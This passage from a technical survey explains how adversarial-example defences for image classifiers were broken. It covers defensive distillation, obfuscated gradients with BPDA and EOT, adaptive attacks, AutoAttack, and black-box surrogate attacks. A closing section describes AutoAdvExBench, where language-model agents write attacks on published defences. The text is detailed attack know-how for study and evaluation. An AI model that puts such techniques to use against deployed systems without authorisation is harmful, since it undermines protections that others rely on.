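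Their experiments seemed to confirm it. They used the attack from their *Limitations* paper, which ranks pixels by how much changing them would favour the target class over the others, with the limit of 112 changes. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images.

The group defined robustness as the average minimum perturbation and estimated it from the number of pixels this attack changed. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at a temperature of T = 20, an increase of 790%. But the attack stopped once it had changed 14.29% of the pixels, and at this temperature it succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts. The average therefore probably came almost entirely from failed runs, which put no bound on the minimum because a smaller perturbation could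 exist that the attack didn't find.

A second attack seemed to support the result. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested the one-step sign method on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

The original paper also reported that 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ on the distilled network, compared with 8 on the ordinary one. Papernot's group took this as evidence of a smoother model. They added that, even if an attacker knew about the defence, it was not clear how the attacker could exploit this.

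### How the defence broke

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shows how distillation enlarges a network's logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times as large in order to give the correct class a high probability. The logits stay that large when the defender sets the temperature back to 1. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

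Logits this large can produce probabilities too small for the computer to represent. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other class has −100. The other class's probability is then e⁻¹¹⁰ times the correct class's, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that Papernot's group used is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the other class's probability to exactly 0 and the correct class's to exactly 1.

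With two classes, the slope of each probability with respect to each logit is plus or minus the product of the two probabilities, which here is 1 × 0 = 0. The gradient for a pixel is this slope multiplied by the rate at which the logits change with the pixel, so it is zero for every pixel, however fast the logits change. The one-step method then returns the original image, because the sign of zero is zero.

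If the attacker first divides the logits by 100, they become 0.1 and −1. The ratio of the probabilities is then e⁻¹·¹, or about 0.33, so the probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25. Their product is about 0.19, which gives the attacker a usable gradient again. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest, so the labels do not change. The minimum perturbation depends only on the labels, so it stays the same too. Since rescaling the logits can make the gradient vanish or reappear without changing the minimum perturbation, a tiny gradient is no evidence that the minimum has grown.

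Carlini and Wagner made this change to the attack of Papernot's group. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and let the attack change one pixel at a time instead of two. With the same limit of 112 pixels, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a network distilled at T = 100, and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. Against an undefended network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. The defence had therefore lost its apparent advantage, but these results do not show that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks and described the comparison as not entirely fair.

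Taking the gradient of the logits directly avoids the rounding problem, but the original attack still fails. It gives equal weight to every change in a logit, even though raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability near zero. Distilled networks have larger logits, which makes this flaw worse.

Rounding does not fully explain this failure, however. Distillation still stops the one-step method when the attacker first divides the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This doesn't help the defender, since stronger attacks succeed.

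In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner used their minimum-size attacks on networks distilled at T = 100. These attacks work on the logits and do not need the softmax. They reached a random target class on every image, with these average sizes:

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
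| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair for MNIST, where the perturbation sizes rose by 12% to 25%. The conclusion fits CIFAR-10 less well, because the L2 and L∞ sizes rose by about 80%, although the distilled L∞ average of 0.023 is still below the common budget of 0.031. All of these figures are upper bounds, so some of the increase may only mean that the attack did slightly worse on distilled networks.

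They also varied the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST. With the old attack, the success rate fell quickly as T rose, as Papernot's group had reported. With the new L2 attack, temperature and average perturbation size had almost no correlation (−0.05). If distillation at high temperatures had pushed adversarial examples further away, the average size should have risen with T.

Fooling a distilled MNIST network had seemed to require changing about 108 of an image's 784 pixels (13.79%). The modified attack reduced this to 36.4, and the L0 attack to 19. The three numbers are not exactly comparable, because the experiments used different temperatures and chose target classes differently, but most of the drop comes from better attacks. Distillation had enlarged the perturbation that one attack could find but had barely changed the smallest perturbation that works, if it changed it at all.

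Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradient becomes useless to the attacker but adversarial examples remain nearby. Dividing the logits by T is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner think that when an attack fails, the defender should find out why and whether a small change would make it work. Papernot's group had already reported the vanishing gradients in their own paper, which gave a clue to why the attack failed.

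## What happens when a defence hides the gradient?

Defensive distillation hid the gradient through an accident of computer arithmetic. Other defences block it because of how they are built. Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence and not from something the network happened to learn. It takes three forms:

- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful slope or is numerically unstable.
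- A stochastic gradient changes from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices while it classifies.
- A vanishing or exploding gradient shrinks to almost nothing, or grows enormously, on its way back through a very long computation.

All three can stop PGD while the minimum perturbation stays where it was, and there is a known answer to each.

### A staircase with 255 steps

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before the model classifies the image:

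h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255

Ordinary digital images already consist of the values that h rounds to, so h does not change them or reduce the classifier's accuracy on them. But a plot of h looks like a staircase, with a slope that is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. The gradient for a pixel is the slope of h multiplied by the classifier's own gradient, so it is zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

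Athalye's group answers this with the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes together from the output back to the input. The attacker keeps the real rounding on the forward pass and swaps in a function with a useful slope on the backward pass. Since h(x) is always close to x, the identity function, with a slope of 1, will do:

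∇ₓ f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at h(x)

The linear classifier from earlier has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 0.6. With the staircase in front of it, the true gradient is zero. With the stand-in, the attacker recovers the weights as the gradient and can move every value in the direction that lowers the score. Each step of 1/255 lowers the score by about 0.12, so the fifth step brings it just below zero. The attack therefore succeeds at 5/255, or about 0.0196, almost exactly the minimum of 0.0195 without the rounding.

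The attacker keeps the real function on the forward pass to compute the gradient at the image the classifier receives. When Athalye's group used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Some real defences closely resembled the staircase. Bit-depth reduction, one of five image transformations that a 2018 paper tested on ImageNet, is the same rounding with fewer levels. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye's group replaced each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which reduced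 these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the attack that the designers used in training was too weak.

### Averaging over the randomness

Another ImageNet defence enlarges each image by a random amount and pads its edges at random. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model for one random choice, but the defence makes a new choice when it classifies the result. The answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over many random choices t before every step:

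∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose the average slope for one pixel is 0.01 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 100 runs gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 gives it 98%.

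The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT, which attacks over many such choices, reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye's group counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off parts of the network at random, had been tested by its designers only with a one-step attack. EOT defeated it by averaging only ten gradients per step.

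An attacker can combine the two techniques against a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images.

### Long computations and a change of variables

Some defences "purify" an image by searching for a similar one that has high probability under a generative model. Each round of the search starts from the output of the last, so the backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor per round. Over 100 rounds, the gradient shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size if every factor is 0.9, and grows almost 14,000-fold if every factor is 1.1.

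The attacker can avoid this calculation with a change of variables. Let g be the purifier, and let h be a differentiable function whose outputs g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. No gradient has to pass through g, because g(x) = x for these images. Rounding has the same property, since it does not change a value that is already rounded.

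Defense-GAN purifies MNIST digits using a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. An attacker can use this generator as h. Athalye's group found values of z whose pictures were close to a real digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier would have left all of these pictures unchanged. Defense-GAN's search for z is imperfect and shifts them slightly, which was enough to make this attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images.

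BPDA defeated PixelDefend, which purifies photographs, without a change of variables. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 and argued that an attack on the whole system was infeasible because the gradients vanish and take too much computation. BPDA replaced the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, and accuracy dropped to 9%.

### Estimating the minimum from slopes

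CLEVER, a 2018 score computed without running an attack, also gives misleading results on the staircase. It measures the gradient at randomly chosen points near an image and extrapolates statistically to estimate the model's Lipschitz constant L there. It then uses L to estimate the distance within which the label is safe.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts the staircase in front of an undefended network. Almost every random point that CLEVER samples then lands on a flat step, where the gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore gives the network a high robustness score, as if its output were constant, although the network is about as fragile as before.

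Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp to answer the possible objection that CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, which cannot have jumps. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, the new function's true L is up to a billion times that of the original network, so a correct calculation would guarantee almost no distance. But a sampler that checks 1,000 points with 3,072 values each has only about a 0.3% chance of hitting even one ramp.

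The example is artificial, and Goodfellow did not measure how often CLEVER fails on real networks. But rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect, as it did with distillation. Someone who knows about the problem can remove the staircase before computing the score, but a high score alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or its gradient is hidden. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and a hidden gradient can make that estimate too high, just as it can make an attack fail.

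### Nine defences from 2018

To find out how common these problems were, Athalye's group examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed white-box robustness for its defence but offered no proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The group counted six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken.

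| Defence | Obfuscated gradient | Test set and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (normalised L2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
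| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (normalised L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

The two defences that survived both train on adversarial examples. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers told Athalye's group that they did not intend it as a defence. Evading it took no special attack, because adversarial examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence also got past the detector.

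The group lists five signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information, so having it should never hurt.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the picture entirely.
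- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In its designers' own tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed one sign of a hidden gradient, which is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. Adversarial examples computed on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Athalye's group acknowledges that the list of signs does not cover every case.

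### Adaptive attacks that did not fit the defence

Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The group then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Eight of them have comparable results on CIFAR-10:

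| Defence | Budget (L∞) | Accuracy reported | Accuracy re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | 0.031 (reported at 0.1) | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
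| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The other five defences do not fit the table. One detector should have caught 71.4% of adversarial examples but caught none, and a second also missed every one. A generative classifier failed on every CIFAR-10 image. A defence for MNIST was reported to keep over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels, but changing a median of 14.8 pixels fooled it, about the same as for an undefended model. The last defence, for speech recognition, raised the median distortion an attacker needed from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

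k-winners-take-all hides its gradient on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many values on or off and make the output jump. The gradient describes only the small plateau around the current point. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations around the image to estimate the average slope over a wider area. The same idea works on the staircase, where two points ten steps apart differ in height by 10/255, which gives a slope of 1 even though every step is flat.

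The error-correcting defence included a calculation that amounted to log(exp(y)). Mathematically this equals y, but a computer loses precision when calculating it, and the attack worked once Tramèr's group removed this step. The original results had shown accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which was a clear warning because that budget is large enough to turn any image a uniform grey. The defenders had cited the graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

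Other evaluations were weak for reasons unrelated to hidden gradients. The ensemble defence had been tested with only ten small PGD steps. Tripling the step size reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack removed the remaining accuracy.

Mixup inference blends the input with random other images. To account for this randomness, the defenders had averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks. Tramèr's group instead included the mixing in the attack, averaged the gradient over the blends at every step, and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5% accuracy under attack, so the defence added almost no robustness.

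Many of these defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence but did not adapt it to their own. Tramèr's group argues that no fixed attack can replace adapting the attack to each defence, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it.

### A fixed set of attacks as a minimum test

AutoAttack, which appeared the same year, is a fixed set of attacks meant to catch careless evaluations without any tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four methods and counted an image as fooled if any one of them succeeded:

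- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress slows, then continues from the best point so far.
- The same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that works.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradient at all.

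The second loss deals with the problem that made distillation look strong. In its basic form, it divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

loss = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If a picture of a cat gets logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the new loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so a defender cannot make its gradient vanish by scaling up the logits. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% with the new loss.

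Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. Adversarially trained models lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, for example, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

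The results for k-winners-take-all show the value and the limits of AutoAttack. It reduced accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack, which alone reduced it to 20.44%. The best gradient method reached only 32.34% and FAB had no effect, so a black-box attack again beat the white-box ones. But the attack that Tramèr's group designed for this defence reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

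### One line of code in Sabre

Some defenders still treated AutoAttack as a substitute for an adaptive attack. Sabre, which filters the input before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of the evaluation code and raised the attack success rate to 100%.

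That line applied BPDA, a technique for recovering a hidden gradient, with the identity function as the stand-in for Sabre's filter. The filter was already differentiable, so the stand-in hid a good gradient by replacing it with a poor one. The designers told Carlini that they had used BPDA simply to ensure differentiability.

The published results should have raised suspicion. Accuracy was still about 93% at a budget of 0.5, and on a set of speech commands it rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. The designers replied that Sabre also removes noise from clean inputs, and filters more strongly when there is more noise. They also said they had used "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing new attacks was outside the scope of their paper.

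They then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision with one small change:

1. The next version rounded the pixel values with a function that was supposed to be differentiable. Its slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Using BPDA for the rounding brought the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 back to 100%, on a model that Carlini had trained with the published code.
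2. Another version rounded to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and put it back for the test. Accuracy fell to 0%.
3. The last version had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. He could not say why the gradient pointed backwards, and the designers did not check his adversarial examples.

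On MNIST, the first revision rounded every pixel to pure black or white, and the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Rounding this coarse removes part of the perturbation as well as hiding the gradient. If the attacker brightens a black pixel by 0.3, the MNIST budget, the defence rounds it back to black. A staircase with 255 steps does not give this protection, because its steps are much smaller than the budget. With steps of 0.1, the attack on MNIST again succeeded every time.

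### Perturbations that look meaningful

*Ensemble everything everywhere* seemed to have better evidence that its gradient worked. When an attacker starts from a blank image and perturbs it without limit towards the class "cat", the result has cat-like features. A useless gradient would be unlikely to produce such features, and earlier robust models had produced them too.

The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and collects class scores from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers from all of that class's values, and uses the third-highest result for each class. The paper reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes, both at 8/255.

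Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the released code. As a first check, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, and most of them disappeared when the group fixed the random choices.

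Their attack combined known techniques. They computed perturbations on a copy of the model that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, and then applied them to the real one. In the table, each row after plain PGD adds to the row above:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
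| Perturbations from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, extra steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. The test used only 100 images per data set, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The 72% came from a larger model that was trained for longer. That model was not public, so the group could not attack it.

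In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program.

Some of the successful perturbations looked meaningful, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, while others did not. Robust models often have gradients that make sense to people, but a model with such gradients can still have very little robustness. ME-Net had already shown this combination in 2020.

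### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Not every recent defence of this kind has failed completely. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet and L∞ perturbation budgets to test defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification, in the hope that compression will discard the perturbation.

One compression model, Hyperprior, clearly masked its gradient. A white-box PGD attack at 4/255 left accuracy at 78.84%, as if there had been no attack. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made almost no difference, so the gradient had contained no useful information. BPDA with the identity function in place of the compression on the backward pass reduced accuracy to 10.94%. Using a network trained to imitate the compression instead reduced it to 0.98%.

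Models that produce realistic reconstructions held up better. Realism here means that the output looks like a natural photograph, even where it differs from the original. A realistic model might invent plausible leaves for a tree whose exact texture the compression has discarded. The CRDR model has an adjustable level of realism, which allowed a direct comparison at 4/255:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
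|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Higher realism also improves accuracy on clean images, but this does not explain the whole gap. After 400 steps, the realistic setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, while the other setting keeps 17%. The table also gives reason to be cautious about the group's other comparisons, most of which used attacks of only ten steps.

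Räber and colleagues conclude that the advantage is real robustness, not masking. They argue that the gradient must be usable because the attack almost always succeeds at 16/255. But unlimited attacks also worked in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, where masking hid adversarial examples at 8/255, and this weakens the argument. The loss around an image was also about six times as variable with CRDR as without it, at both levels of realism. And the six attacks in the main comparison did not include averaging over nearby points, which broke k-winners-take-all, another defence with no randomness. So realistic reconstructions are harder for current attacks, but how much of this comes from a larger minimum perturbation remains open. Adding CRDR to eleven models that were already robust lowered the accuracy of all of them.

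### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model could do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on these examples was less than half its accuracy on clean images.

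In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences (21%). The paper gives 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its counts for that model vary between six and nine. The older model did better on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24, while the newer one broke 13.

The agent worked in four stages and succeeded on fewer defences at each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, and successfully attacked 13 with a one-step attack and 11 with an iterative attack. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence had an obfuscated gradient that didn't lead towards adversarial examples, the agents never found the right fix. They also had trouble with old software, and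 no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library.

The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so an attacker at the end of 2026 could probably break well over 37% of the real defences automatically.

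## How can an attacker without access to the model get a usable gradient?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can often still send it images and read the outputs. The attacker can train a surrogate model, compute perturbations with the surrogate's exact gradient, and rely on transfer, which means that the same perturbations also fool the target. Alternatively, the attacker can estimate the target's own gradient, with some error, from how its outputs change as the input changes. Some attacks combine both methods, for example by using a surrogate's gradient to choose which queries to send.

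### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the attacker very little to work with. Their attacker has no large training set, does not know the target's architecture, and sees only the label for each image, without any probabilities. For handwritten digits, the attack works as follows:

1. Seed set: collect a few images, such as ten examples of each digit.
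2. Architecture: choose a type of network that suits images.
3. Labels: send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Training: train the surrogate on the images with those labels.
5. Augmentation: make one new image from each existing one, using the surrogate's gradient.
6. Repeat: go back to the labelling step with the enlarged set, for about six rounds.
7. Attack: compute adversarial examples on the surrogate and send them to the target.

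The augmentation step uses the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

where y is the label that the target gave to x, F_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The name "Jacobian-based augmentation" comes from the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help to show where its decision boundary runs. Papernot's group also tried choosing the new points with random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from them.

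Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 seeds grow to 6,400 after six rounds, and each image requires one query. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. The group reduced this to 3,600 by augmenting only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third.

The researchers tested the attack on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that automatically trained a classifier on data a customer uploaded. The targets were therefore MNIST classifiers that the researchers had trained through these services, not the companies' own image-recognition products. The services did not give them access to the trained models. All the attacks used the one-step sign method with ε = 0.3.

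MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate. It misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples when the seeds were 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when they were 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The two surrogates classified only 81% and 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so a surrogate can be a poor classifier and still be useful to an attacker.

For Amazon and Google, the group compared a neural-network surrogate with logistic regression, a much simpler linear model. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified:

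| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simple surrogate worked so well with only 800 queries.

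These rates are weak evidence about small perturbations of photographs, because a budget of 0.3 suits only MNIST. The paper also reports transfer rates of 64% to 69% for traffic signs at ε = 0.3, but the researchers had rescaled those images by their standard deviation, so this 0.3 is not on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

Papernot's group concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect on transfer. In one of their tests at ε = 0.4, though, the transfer rate was 76% for a surrogate with the target's architecture and 43% for one without convolutional layers, which scan an image in small patches. The differences shrank at larger values of ε.

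### Why a perturbation transfers

The linear classifier from earlier shows why a rough copy can be enough. An attacker who knows the signs of all 3,072 weights can change its label with ε ≈ 0.0195. Suppose that a surrogate has the right sign for only a share p of the weights. The attacker then moves some pixels the wrong way, and the score falls by

30.72ε × (2p − 1)

An attacker who gets 75% of the gradient signs right needs ε ≈ 0.039, and one who gets 60% right needs about 0.098. At 50%, the changes cancel and the score doesn't move. At the common budget of 8/255, the attack works if at least about 81% of the signs are right. An attack that uses an imperfect surrogate can therefore still fool the target, but it usually needs a larger perturbation than a white-box attack.

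Papernot's group proposed the same explanation for deep networks and compared the gradient signs of their surrogates with those of a target over the 10,000 MNIST test images. A chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of data are from being independent, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are. Surrogates with lower transfer rates agreed with the target on fewer pixels. But the chi-square score predicts transfer poorly, since the surrogate with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate.

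In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared running the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on an MNIST model with running it on a surrogate of the same architecture. The direct attack always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.48. The examples made on the surrogate fooled the target 33.3% of the time, with an average perturbation of 3.61. These perturbations were larger partly because the researchers had set the attack to go well past the surrogate's boundary so that more examples would transfer.

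### Why hiding the target's gradient does not help

A surrogate learns from the target's labels, and a defence that only makes the target's gradient vanish doesn't change those labels. If the attacker trains the surrogate in the ordinary way, the surrogate has a normal gradient, whatever the defender did to the target's gradient.

Papernot's group tested this on MNIST networks with defensive distillation at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The one-step method failed when they computed the perturbation directly on these networks, but worked at every temperature when they computed it on a surrogate.

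They also attacked networks that they had trained on one-step adversarial examples. The table compares the error rates when the attacker uses the target's own gradient and when the attacker uses a surrogate's:

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Target's gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
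| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The direct attack had missed some of the weakness of the network trained at 0.15. The network trained at 0.3 resisted both attacks at that budget, although the surrogate's examples fooled the surrogate itself 93.55% of the time. The group concluded that training with larger perturbations stops the black-box attack. But every attack in this table took a single step, and Mądry's group found that networks trained in this way can still fail against PGD. The 1.31% may therefore be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the robustness of the network.

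*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reported the same problem on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network that Kurakin and other researchers had trained on one-step examples was vulnerable to black-box attacks. They had expected it to be safe from these because it resisted one-step attacks, and the iterative attacks that did fool it rarely transferred. The network's error rate was 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under a white-box one-step attack at 16/256, but perturbations computed on other, undefended networks raised it to as much as 40.8%.

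Their explanation is that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, or it can change its own gradient so that the one-step method produces weak examples. This network had done the second. Its loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction. Two further results support this:

- Examples computed on the defended network were also weaker against other networks. They caused 31.1% errors on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the undefended Inception v3.
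- Taking a random step of half the budget before computing the gradient raised the white-box error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The random step moved the attacker away from the sharply curved region.

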